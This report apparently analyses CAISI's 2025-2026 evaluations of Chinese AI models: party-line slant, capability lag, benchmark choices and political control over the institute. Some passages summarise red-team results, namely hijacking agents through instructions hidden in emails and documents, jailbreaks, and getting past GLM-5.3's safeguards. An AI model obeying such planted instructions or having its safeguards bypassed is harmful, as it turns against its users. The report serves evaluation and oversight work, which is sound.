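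CAISI may have understated the problem by asking only about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava that studies Asia, describes an experiment with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of minorities. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under Communist Party leadership. Claude graded each answer from 0 (no needless mention of China) to 3 (barely addressed the country in question).

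Excluding Taiwan, about 10 per cent of the English answers (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3. CEIAS emphasises the ten most affected topics, where the rate was 24 per cent in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. The table shows its results for those topics next to CAISI's. The two tests' percentages measure different things, so they can be used to compare languages within a row but not to rank models across the tests.

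| Model | Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI: talking points agreed with (first question set) | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI: talking points agreed with (enlarged set) | 7% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | CEIAS: answers that Chinese positions took over | 35% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | CEIAS: same | 41% | 83% |
| GLM-5 | CEIAS: same | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | CEIAS: same | about 14% | about 14% |

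The choice of topic strongly affects the results. Qwen performed best of the four models in Mandarin overall, but it failed on 97.5 per cent of the questions about Taiwan, worse than the other three. Even its answer to a question about Taiwanese food included a statement that the island belongs to China. Qwen would therefore look like the model most obedient to the party in a test with many questions about Taiwan, but fairly independent in one about human rights elsewhere.

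CEIAS tested no American models and asked each model each question only once. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, whose providers may add their own instructions, so its figures describe what a typical user of that service might see.

### Language and the model itself

The studies differ on how much the language of the prompt matters. The China Media Project, CEIAS and CAISI all found that Chinese models follow the party line far more closely in Chinese than in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, reports nearly identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

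Part of the explanation may be what each team tested. CAISI's local tests of DeepSeek excluded a public chatbot's filters, which could block a subject in any language. Some of DeepSeek's censorship works this way. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of R1 covering 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's own service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

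CAISI's approach was right for a report on open-weight models because it shows what people get when they download one. *R1dacted* (2025) supports the view that the censorship is in the model itself. It collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and found that the older V3 censored the same prompts at a much lower rate, which fits the China Media Project's figures. The collection cannot show how common censorship is, because it includes only prompts that R1 censored.

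However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a version of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not diverge from mostly Western models on questions about China, while the standard version did. The host may have altered the model or its instructions. Ozerov found that modifying Alibaba's Qwen partly removed the slant, though the original positions still appeared at times. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* likewise reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. The agency exists to counter foreign influence, so it is not neutral, but unlike the US center, it does not answer to the US commerce secretary.

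American models have the problem too, as CAISI's own figure of 2 to 3 per cent shows. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that researchers had found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. American developers have no duty to please the party, but they train their models on Chinese text, and the Chinese government has spent decades controlling what people publish in Chinese.

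Newer models divide even less neatly by country. In October 2026 Ozerov tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of questions in five languages. DeepSeek R1 was the most pro-China, and Chinese models took the next five places. Below them the order was mixed, and the American Laguna S 2.1 ranked as more pro-China than two Chinese models. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov's definition of "pro-China" included describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so his score also depends on political values, which he stated openly.

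### Testing for one government's narratives

The outside studies give good reason to believe CAISI's main result. Academics, a propaganda research group and a European think tank all used questions that no American official wrote, and all found that Chinese models favour the party's positions. Even if someone had altered CAISI's figures to make DeepSeek look more compliant with the party, these studies suggest that the direction of the result would still be right.

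The question is still political despite this agreement. The White House chose the party and the country, and most of the outside researchers also set out to study China. Hartford objected that CAISI never tested American models for American bias: "Only Chinese bias counts as a security risk, apparently." CAISI did run its China questions on American models. That comparison is necessary, but it only measures whether those models repeat Chinese positions, so an American model could repeat doubtful State Department claims and still get a perfect score.

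A symmetric test would put several governments' narratives to all the models. If V3.1 agreed with 12 per cent of misleading Chinese narratives and 3 per cent of misleading American ones, while GPT-5 did the reverse, the results would suggest that models favour the country they come from, and a buyer in Brazil or Kenya would have reason to be wary of both. If GPT-5 instead agreed with 3 per cent of each, China's models would be the exception, and the administration's case would be much stronger than it is now, when CAISI's published results are consistent with either outcome.

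*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* comes closest to such a test. It used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1 stood out from the other models on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones, which counts against the idea that it is unusual on politics generally. However, the method measures how far a model departs from a group of mostly Western models, so it would not detect a slant towards American positions that all of them shared.

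There is also limited evidence that Chinese models can repeat other governments' narratives. Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security. Some of DeepSeek's answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that testing even a Chinese model only for Chinese narratives misses part of what a user might want to know.

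Defenders of the assignment can reply that China is a special case because its law requires political alignment. Rules from 2023 require providers of public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to complete a security assessment before launch. According to CEIAS, a provider must submit a test of 2,000 questions and show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90 per cent of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. According to Pan and Xu, the Chinese regulator also audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions. The United States has no comparable rules for models sold to the public, and its order on "woke AI" covers only what federal agencies buy.

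The law strengthens the case for testing Chinese models first. A slant that a government imposes on every public service differs from one that a model absorbs from its training data, because the government can tighten the rules whenever it likes. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, saw merit in the assignment on these or similar grounds, though it noted that talk of "American values" might make some readers uneasy. Hartford drew the opposite conclusion from the law and dismissed the finding as unsurprising. But an expected result can still be useful, because the law is not enough to predict how a particular model behaves. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from companies under the same rules, yet in English one failed five times as often as the other.

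The law is a weaker argument for testing only Chinese models, because it gives a reason to expect a slant in them but does not show that other models have none. An error in an American model can mislead readers just as much, even if nobody ordered it. The law's effect is also uncertain. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far fewer questions than later Chinese models, but Pan and Xu noted that its academic origins might explain this and that their study could not prove cause and effect. Testing models from other countries, both those with strict censorship and those with none, would help separate the law's effect from that of the training text.

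A symmetric test would also measure agreement with misleading American narratives. CAISI's staff would have to list those narratives, and some would probably be statements by the president or the commerce secretary. The secretary can dismiss these officials, so they are unlikely to volunteer to write the list. CAISI could start with Russian and Iranian narratives, which carry no such risk, and have a panel from outside the government write and publish the American list. It already runs American and Chinese models through the same questions, so the extra work would mostly be agreeing on what to ask.

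## Later reports on Chinese models, December 2025 to autumn 2026

CAISI reported on five more Chinese models in the twelve months after the DeepSeek report, and a slant should be easier to detect across six reports than in one. Lutnick had publicly committed to American dominance, so if CAISI's superiors dictated its findings, every report should favor American models. This test is imperfect, because officials who want to restrict Chinese AI may also welcome evidence that a Chinese model is strong.

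### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. NIST called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but said it lagged behind leading American models. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI had also used for DeepSeek, Kimi averaged 72.6 per cent, almost the same as Opus 4 (72.8) and well below GPT-5 (81.3). It beat gpt-oss, the open American model, on seven of the eight. Kimi had the highest score of any model in one mathematics contest, 93.1 per cent against GPT-5's 91.8, but the difference was less than one problem.

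NIST described Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber tasks and mathematics. But Kimi had improved most in those two fields, by about 7 percentage points each, compared with less than 2 in software engineering and in science and knowledge. The wording may have been a drafting slip, but it made Kimi look weaker than the scores did.

NIST also pointed out that few people were using Kimi, which had less than 5 per cent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own. CAISI repeated its test of party talking points, but the published evaluation has no cost comparison and no results on hijacking or jailbreaking, which were the most damaging part of the DeepSeek report. NIST quoted no official and said soberly that the release showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

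CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. This evaluation also left out the talking points and covered only capability and cost. Its main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

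| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber: hacking contest tasks | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
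| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close to V4 in both performance and price per token. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI listed V4's lower cost among its key findings. Seven months earlier, NIST had announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, and summaries such as dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* had repeated the point.

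CAISI's choice of a cheap American model still kept V4's cost advantage small. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4 with the more expensive Opus 4.5. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI had good reason to match models by quality, but the British figures show that a different comparison could have made V4's cost advantage look much larger.

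The cost finding fitted what the White House was already saying, although it looks unwelcome to the administration. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to the memorandum, models that foreign companies make this way "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". Eight days later, CAISI described a model that did well on the benchmarks its developer had picked, did worse on others and was cheap. CAISI did not mention distillation, and nothing suggests that the memorandum influenced its tests, but the result is weaker evidence of independence than it would have been in September 2025.

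### How CAISI estimates the lag

The eight-month figure comes from item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate how able students are and how hard each exam question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it.

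The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. A lead of D points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

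GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1 and succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that V4 solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

These percentages apply to individual tasks, and the gap on a whole benchmark can be much smaller. If a benchmark had 45 tasks that both models always solve, 45 that neither ever solves, and 10 that V4 solves half the time, V4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 54. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.

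CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models reached V4's level, which was about when GPT-5 came out, eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the margin of error CAISI gives for V4's rating, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month. The choice of benchmarks makes a much larger difference, since DeepSeek's selection implied a lag of two months and CAISI's a lag of eight.

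### GLM-5.2 and the hijacking result

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) opens by calling the model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. This was bad news for an administration that wanted America to lead in open models too. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and on cyber tasks about equal to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those dates imply lags of about six and four months, but the report does not state them, whereas CAISI's V4 report began with the lag in months.

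The hijacking result was harder to reconcile with Lutnick's warning that foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI simulated an office in which an AI agent handles emails, calendar events and documents, and hid malicious instructions in all three. For each model and situation, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the DeepSeek report, R1-0528 had been far easier to hijack than the leading American models.

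CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would rank in general.

CAISI called the results on misuse "mixed". GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software flaws without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Even good resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection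 when users can remove a model's safeguards.

The announcement contained the same findings and no statement from an official. According to CAISI (2026), staff completed the assessment on 8 July, but CAISI did not publish it until 17 July. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. That edit was harmless, and there is no sign that anyone changed a finding. The nine-day gap is more interesting because CAISI's publications were reportedly halted in June.

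### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Six days after the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber capabilities and placed K3 "significantly below" the latest leading models but above GLM-5.2.

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and K3 scored 32.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it for an average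 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

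Of the later reports, this one suited the official line best, and Lutnick reportedly cited it as proof of American dominance, though NIST's page carries no statement from him. An American official would also have found its results the hardest to alter, because the British institute would have had to agree to the change. The two institutes called the report preliminary and warned that K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than those of other models because it rested on ExploitBench alone. They did not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench here but 21.4 per cent in CAISI's earlier report. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with the American models.

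CAISI revised its ranking of open-weight models again in September. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, after warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

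Outside tests support that judgement. The security research firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two GLM models share a base model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* (2026). The improvement must therefore have come from later training, which means a test report can go out of date within a couple of months.

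Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic were more alarmed about the safeguards. They got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion, but the weights are public, so anyone can check it.

### Benchmarks and how CAISI weighted them

The choice of benchmarks can change the lag by months, so it matters who chose them and when. In the V4 report, CAISI wrote that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" rather than picking benchmarks after seeing the results. Pre-committing is good practice, but CAISI did not publish its list in advance, so outsiders have to trust that it kept to the list.

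Between May and July, CAISI also dropped the abstract reasoning benchmark and added ExploitBench, without giving a reason for either change. Dropping abstract reasoning probably helped Chinese models, since V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on it. Adding ExploitBench hurt them, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. An evaluator trying to widen the American lead would have added ExploitBench but kept the abstract reasoning benchmark.

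CAISI took some trouble to be fair to the Chinese models. An open-weight model can score badly because the tester has set it up wrongly, so CAISI first reproduced the developers' scores, on one science test for V4 and on a science test and a mathematics contest for GLM-5.2. In the mathematics tests CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and reported that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI could easily have justified leaving the prompt out if it had been under orders to make GLM-5.2 look weak.

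However, the reproduced scores come from question-and-answer tests, while the Chinese models trailed mostly on agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Results on agent tasks depend on the software around the model and on how many tokens it may use. CAISI gave every model the same token limit, but V4's tokens are so much cheaper that a customer with a fixed budget could let it work much longer than Opus. UK AISI estimated that the same 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4.

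Outsiders cannot run two of the nine benchmarks in the V4 report: PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and the restricted version of ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 4.8 points on a simple average of all nine, but by only 1.4 points without those two. Most of Opus 4.6's lead therefore comes from results that outsiders cannot reproduce. The difference may not reflect bias in the tests, since a model that had learned the public benchmarks would also do worse on these two. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help readers judge whether its tasks are fair.

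The weighting also mattered. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as three mathematics contests combined. V4 did worst in abstract reasoning and cyber, the two fields with only one benchmark in the table. Averaging by field instead of by benchmark raises Opus 4.6's lead from 4.8 points to almost 8. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from only part of the tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. Equal weighting is a natural choice, and counting the mathematics contests separately would have been at least as arbitrary. CAISI could show how much the choice matters by publishing the lag under several weightings.

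For GLM-5.2 and K3, CAISI measured the capabilities of closed American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, but in the GLM-5.2 report it measured their resistance to misuse with those safeguards on. Each setting suits its purpose, and CAISI disclosed both. But the public cannot use the versions that earned the high cyber scores, so a reader who combines the two sets of results will wrongly think that a single American product has both the hacking ability and the resistance to misuse that CAISI measured.

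### Independent estimates of the gap

UK AISI's tests are the closest check on CAISI's figures. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had named, on 70 of its own short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI put V4 five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack V4 did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not at the frontier even when new.

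Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, using the cyber index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Mozilla, which makes open-source software and favours open models, put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

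| Source | Model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | General | 4 months |

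CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 is the longest in the table, but its four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's cyber skills is among the shortest. An institute inflating the American lead would be very unlikely to choose a figure at the low end of the British range in the field its superiors cared about most. The estimates cover different models and fields, so they cannot confirm any one figure to the month. The British and American institutes also work together, so their estimates are not fully independent.

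*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) made a more basic objection to such comparisons, arguing that it is a mistake to measure models from different years with one set of benchmarks because every benchmark is a product of its time. For example, every model in the V4 report scored at least 90 per cent on the mathematics contests in CAISI's list, so those contests can barely distinguish a good model from a better one. CAISI's statistical method helps because it can combine older benchmarks with newer, harder ones, but someone still has to decide when to retire a test.

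### What disappeared from the reports

The reports became less political after the first one, as the table shows for those published up to July 2026.

| Report | Subjects | Test of party talking points | Quotation from a political appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V3.1, September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, adoption | Yes | Yes, from Lutnick |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capability, adoption | Yes | No |
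| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capability, cost | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber capability | No | No |

After two reports, CAISI stopped publishing evidence of Chinese propaganda, even though outside researchers kept finding the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Chinese models' answers during 2026. That is odd if the administration was using CAISI mainly to produce such evidence.

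The staff may have had more urgent work. According to UK AISI, two American models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen, and CAISI's next reports concentrated on hacking. But if the staff were ordered to drop the test, that order would be just as political as the order to run it. CAISI may also have continued the tests without publishing the results, which the Action Plan permits with the phrase "as appropriate". Khanna suspected something similar. In his August 2026 letter to Lutnick, he complained of CAISI's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation" and asked whether it would test future models for propaganda. Khanna is a Democrat, so pressure for this test no longer came only from the administration that had ordered it.

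After September 2025, these announcements no longer quoted a secretary summarizing the findings, so readers saw CAISI's own wording first. That wording was usually cautious. For example, CAISI used "probably" in its main claims about GLM-5.2.

### Only Chinese models

Judging by NIST's list of CAISI's updates, every model that CAISI has focused on in a published report since its renaming in June 2025 was Chinese. American models appear in these reports only for comparison. CAISI was less one-sided under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The same list includes a test of an American model that the institute and its British counterpart carried out before the model's release.

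In the same reports, the models that completed the most serious stage of an attack on 20 of 41 browser flaws were American, as were the best performers in the simulated company network. Lutnick could cite these results as evidence of American dominance, but a security official could also see them as a warning, because the White House had expected dangers to appear in American models first. CAISI presented the scores as a comparison for Chinese models and published no separate assessment of the American models that achieved them.

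Reasonable arguments support this choice. American companies might stop sharing their models with CAISI if it published its findings. They can also monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. These arguments justify publishing more about open-weight models than about closed ones, but they don't justify publishing only about Chinese open-weight models.

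These reports are good evidence that CAISI's superiors do not dictate its results. Its staff reported that one Chinese model was cheaper than its American counterpart, that another led the world's open-weight models and that no public attack could hijack it. Outside tests broadly agree with the figures that outsiders can check. However, the choice of targets suggests political direction, since five reports in a row covered only models from China, the country the White House had named. CAISI could have evaluated OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in the same way as GLM-5.2 without the company's permission.

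## Directors, reporting lines and control over publication

CAISI's superiors can affect what the public learns without changing its tests, by choosing who runs CAISI and what it may publish. In 2026 the Commerce Department replaced one director within days, and the next left after three months. Anonymous officials told journalists that the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The table lists the main events and the kind of evidence for each.

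| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves | Her own announcement |
| 3 March 2025 | The Commerce Department dismisses 73 NIST employees | Anonymous sources |
| April 2026 | The department replaces Collin Burns with Chris Fall | Public statement; the reasons come from anonymous sources |
| About April 2026 | Lutnick invites two White House officials to co-manage CAISI | Anonymous Commerce official |
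| May 2026 | A notice about testing agreements disappears from the web | Press report; a copy of the notice; its absence from NIST's list |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on classified testing of AI models | Published order |
| By 9 June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Anonymous sources; the White House neither confirmed nor denied it |
| 20 July 2026 | Fall resigns | Public statement |
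| July to September 2026 | CAISI publishes three assessments of Chinese models | NIST's website |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI has a new name | NIST's website |
| 12 October 2026 | Press report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | Anonymous White House official |
| 8 November 2026 | Press report that CAISI officials have to report informally to the White House | Two anonymous former officials |
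| 24 November 2026 | CAISI publishes draft guidance under its new name | NIST's website |

Public statements confirm who came and went, but most claims about who gave orders to whom come from people who would not be named.

### Staff losses in early 2025

About two weeks after Trump took office, Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction uncertain under Trump. New administrations often bring in their own people, so her departure reveals little about political control.

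The threat to her staff looked more serious. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would leave the AI Safety Institute severely short of staff. Probation usually covers the first year of federal employment, and most of the institute's staff were still in that period because it was so new. Fortune (2025) wrote that the cuts might end the institute.

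The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees across NIST. Of these, 42 worked on the government's semiconductor programme and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (Nextgov, 2025) gave the same totals.

CAISI therefore kept most of the people who could have objected to a bad test. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that many people said CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. That continuity is evidence against a political purge, although the Associated Press reported in November that staff had since left.

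### Two directors in three months

Accounts of Burns's removal in April 2026 differ on whether he had started the job. According to The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and training when the department chose Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Associated Press wrote that the department had hired and then fired him within days, while Transformer and Khanna said he was removed four days into his tenure.

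The department gave no reason. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* stated that the administration had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, his most recent employer. Transformer wrote only that people attributed the move "in part" to the administration's antipathy towards the company. The explanation is plausible, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

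Burns had just left Anthropic and would have led a unit that tests its models, which was also a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. But the department must have known his employment history when it picked him, so concern about a conflict of interest does not explain why it changed its mind so late.

Burns's removal is evidence that politics influenced who could lead CAISI. It cannot have been punishment for a finding, because he did not have time to publish anything. But his replacement, Fall, was not an obvious partisan. According to MeriTalk, Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

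Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an unnamed department official said his appointment had always been temporary. The department hadn't mentioned this in April, when it announced him as "the next Director". According to Quartz (2026), the department gave no reason for his departure and Trump's spokesperson declined to comment. Khanna's letter to Lutnick is inconsistent, saying in one passage that Fall resigned and in another that "public reporting" indicates the White House ousted him. The available press accounts support only the resignation.

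Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none on 8 November. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to defend CAISI's work when another part of the government wants to delay or suppress it.

### The invitation to co-manage CAISI

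Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI with him. Kratsios heads the White House science office and co-wrote the AI Action Plan. Cairncross, the national cyber director, coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy. Reuters reported the invitation in October, citing The Information, a technology news site, which attributed it to a senior Commerce official.

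This is weak evidence for an important claim, and the account does not establish whether the two men accepted or what co-managing would have involved. By law, NIST's director reports to the commerce secretary, and neither White House official is in that reporting line. If the arrangement existed, Lutnick was sharing power that Congress had given him, and outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for a decision to publish or withhold a report.

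He may have been trying to keep the work in his department. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. Offering Cairncross a share in CAISI could have made a rival testing programme less attractive.

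### The notice that disappeared

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. According to the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

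Later that month the Commerce Department removed the material about these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST's list of CAISI updates does not include the announcement, though it includes CAISI's March agreement with GSA and the DeepSeek V4 report from 1 May. Somebody may have published the announcement before the White House or one of the companies had approved it. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

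In July, after the notice had been deleted, two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still evaluating frontier models. The deletion removed from public view an official description of the programme and a useful count of its evaluations. CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by then, including some of unreleased models. It had published three reports on particular models since its renaming, all on Chinese models. CAISI was therefore already withholding its findings on American models before anyone reported an order to stop publishing.

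### The reported order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their wider release. The order gives security officials the central role. According to a letter from the Republican senator Budd (2026), the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must create a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, is not one of the three officials.

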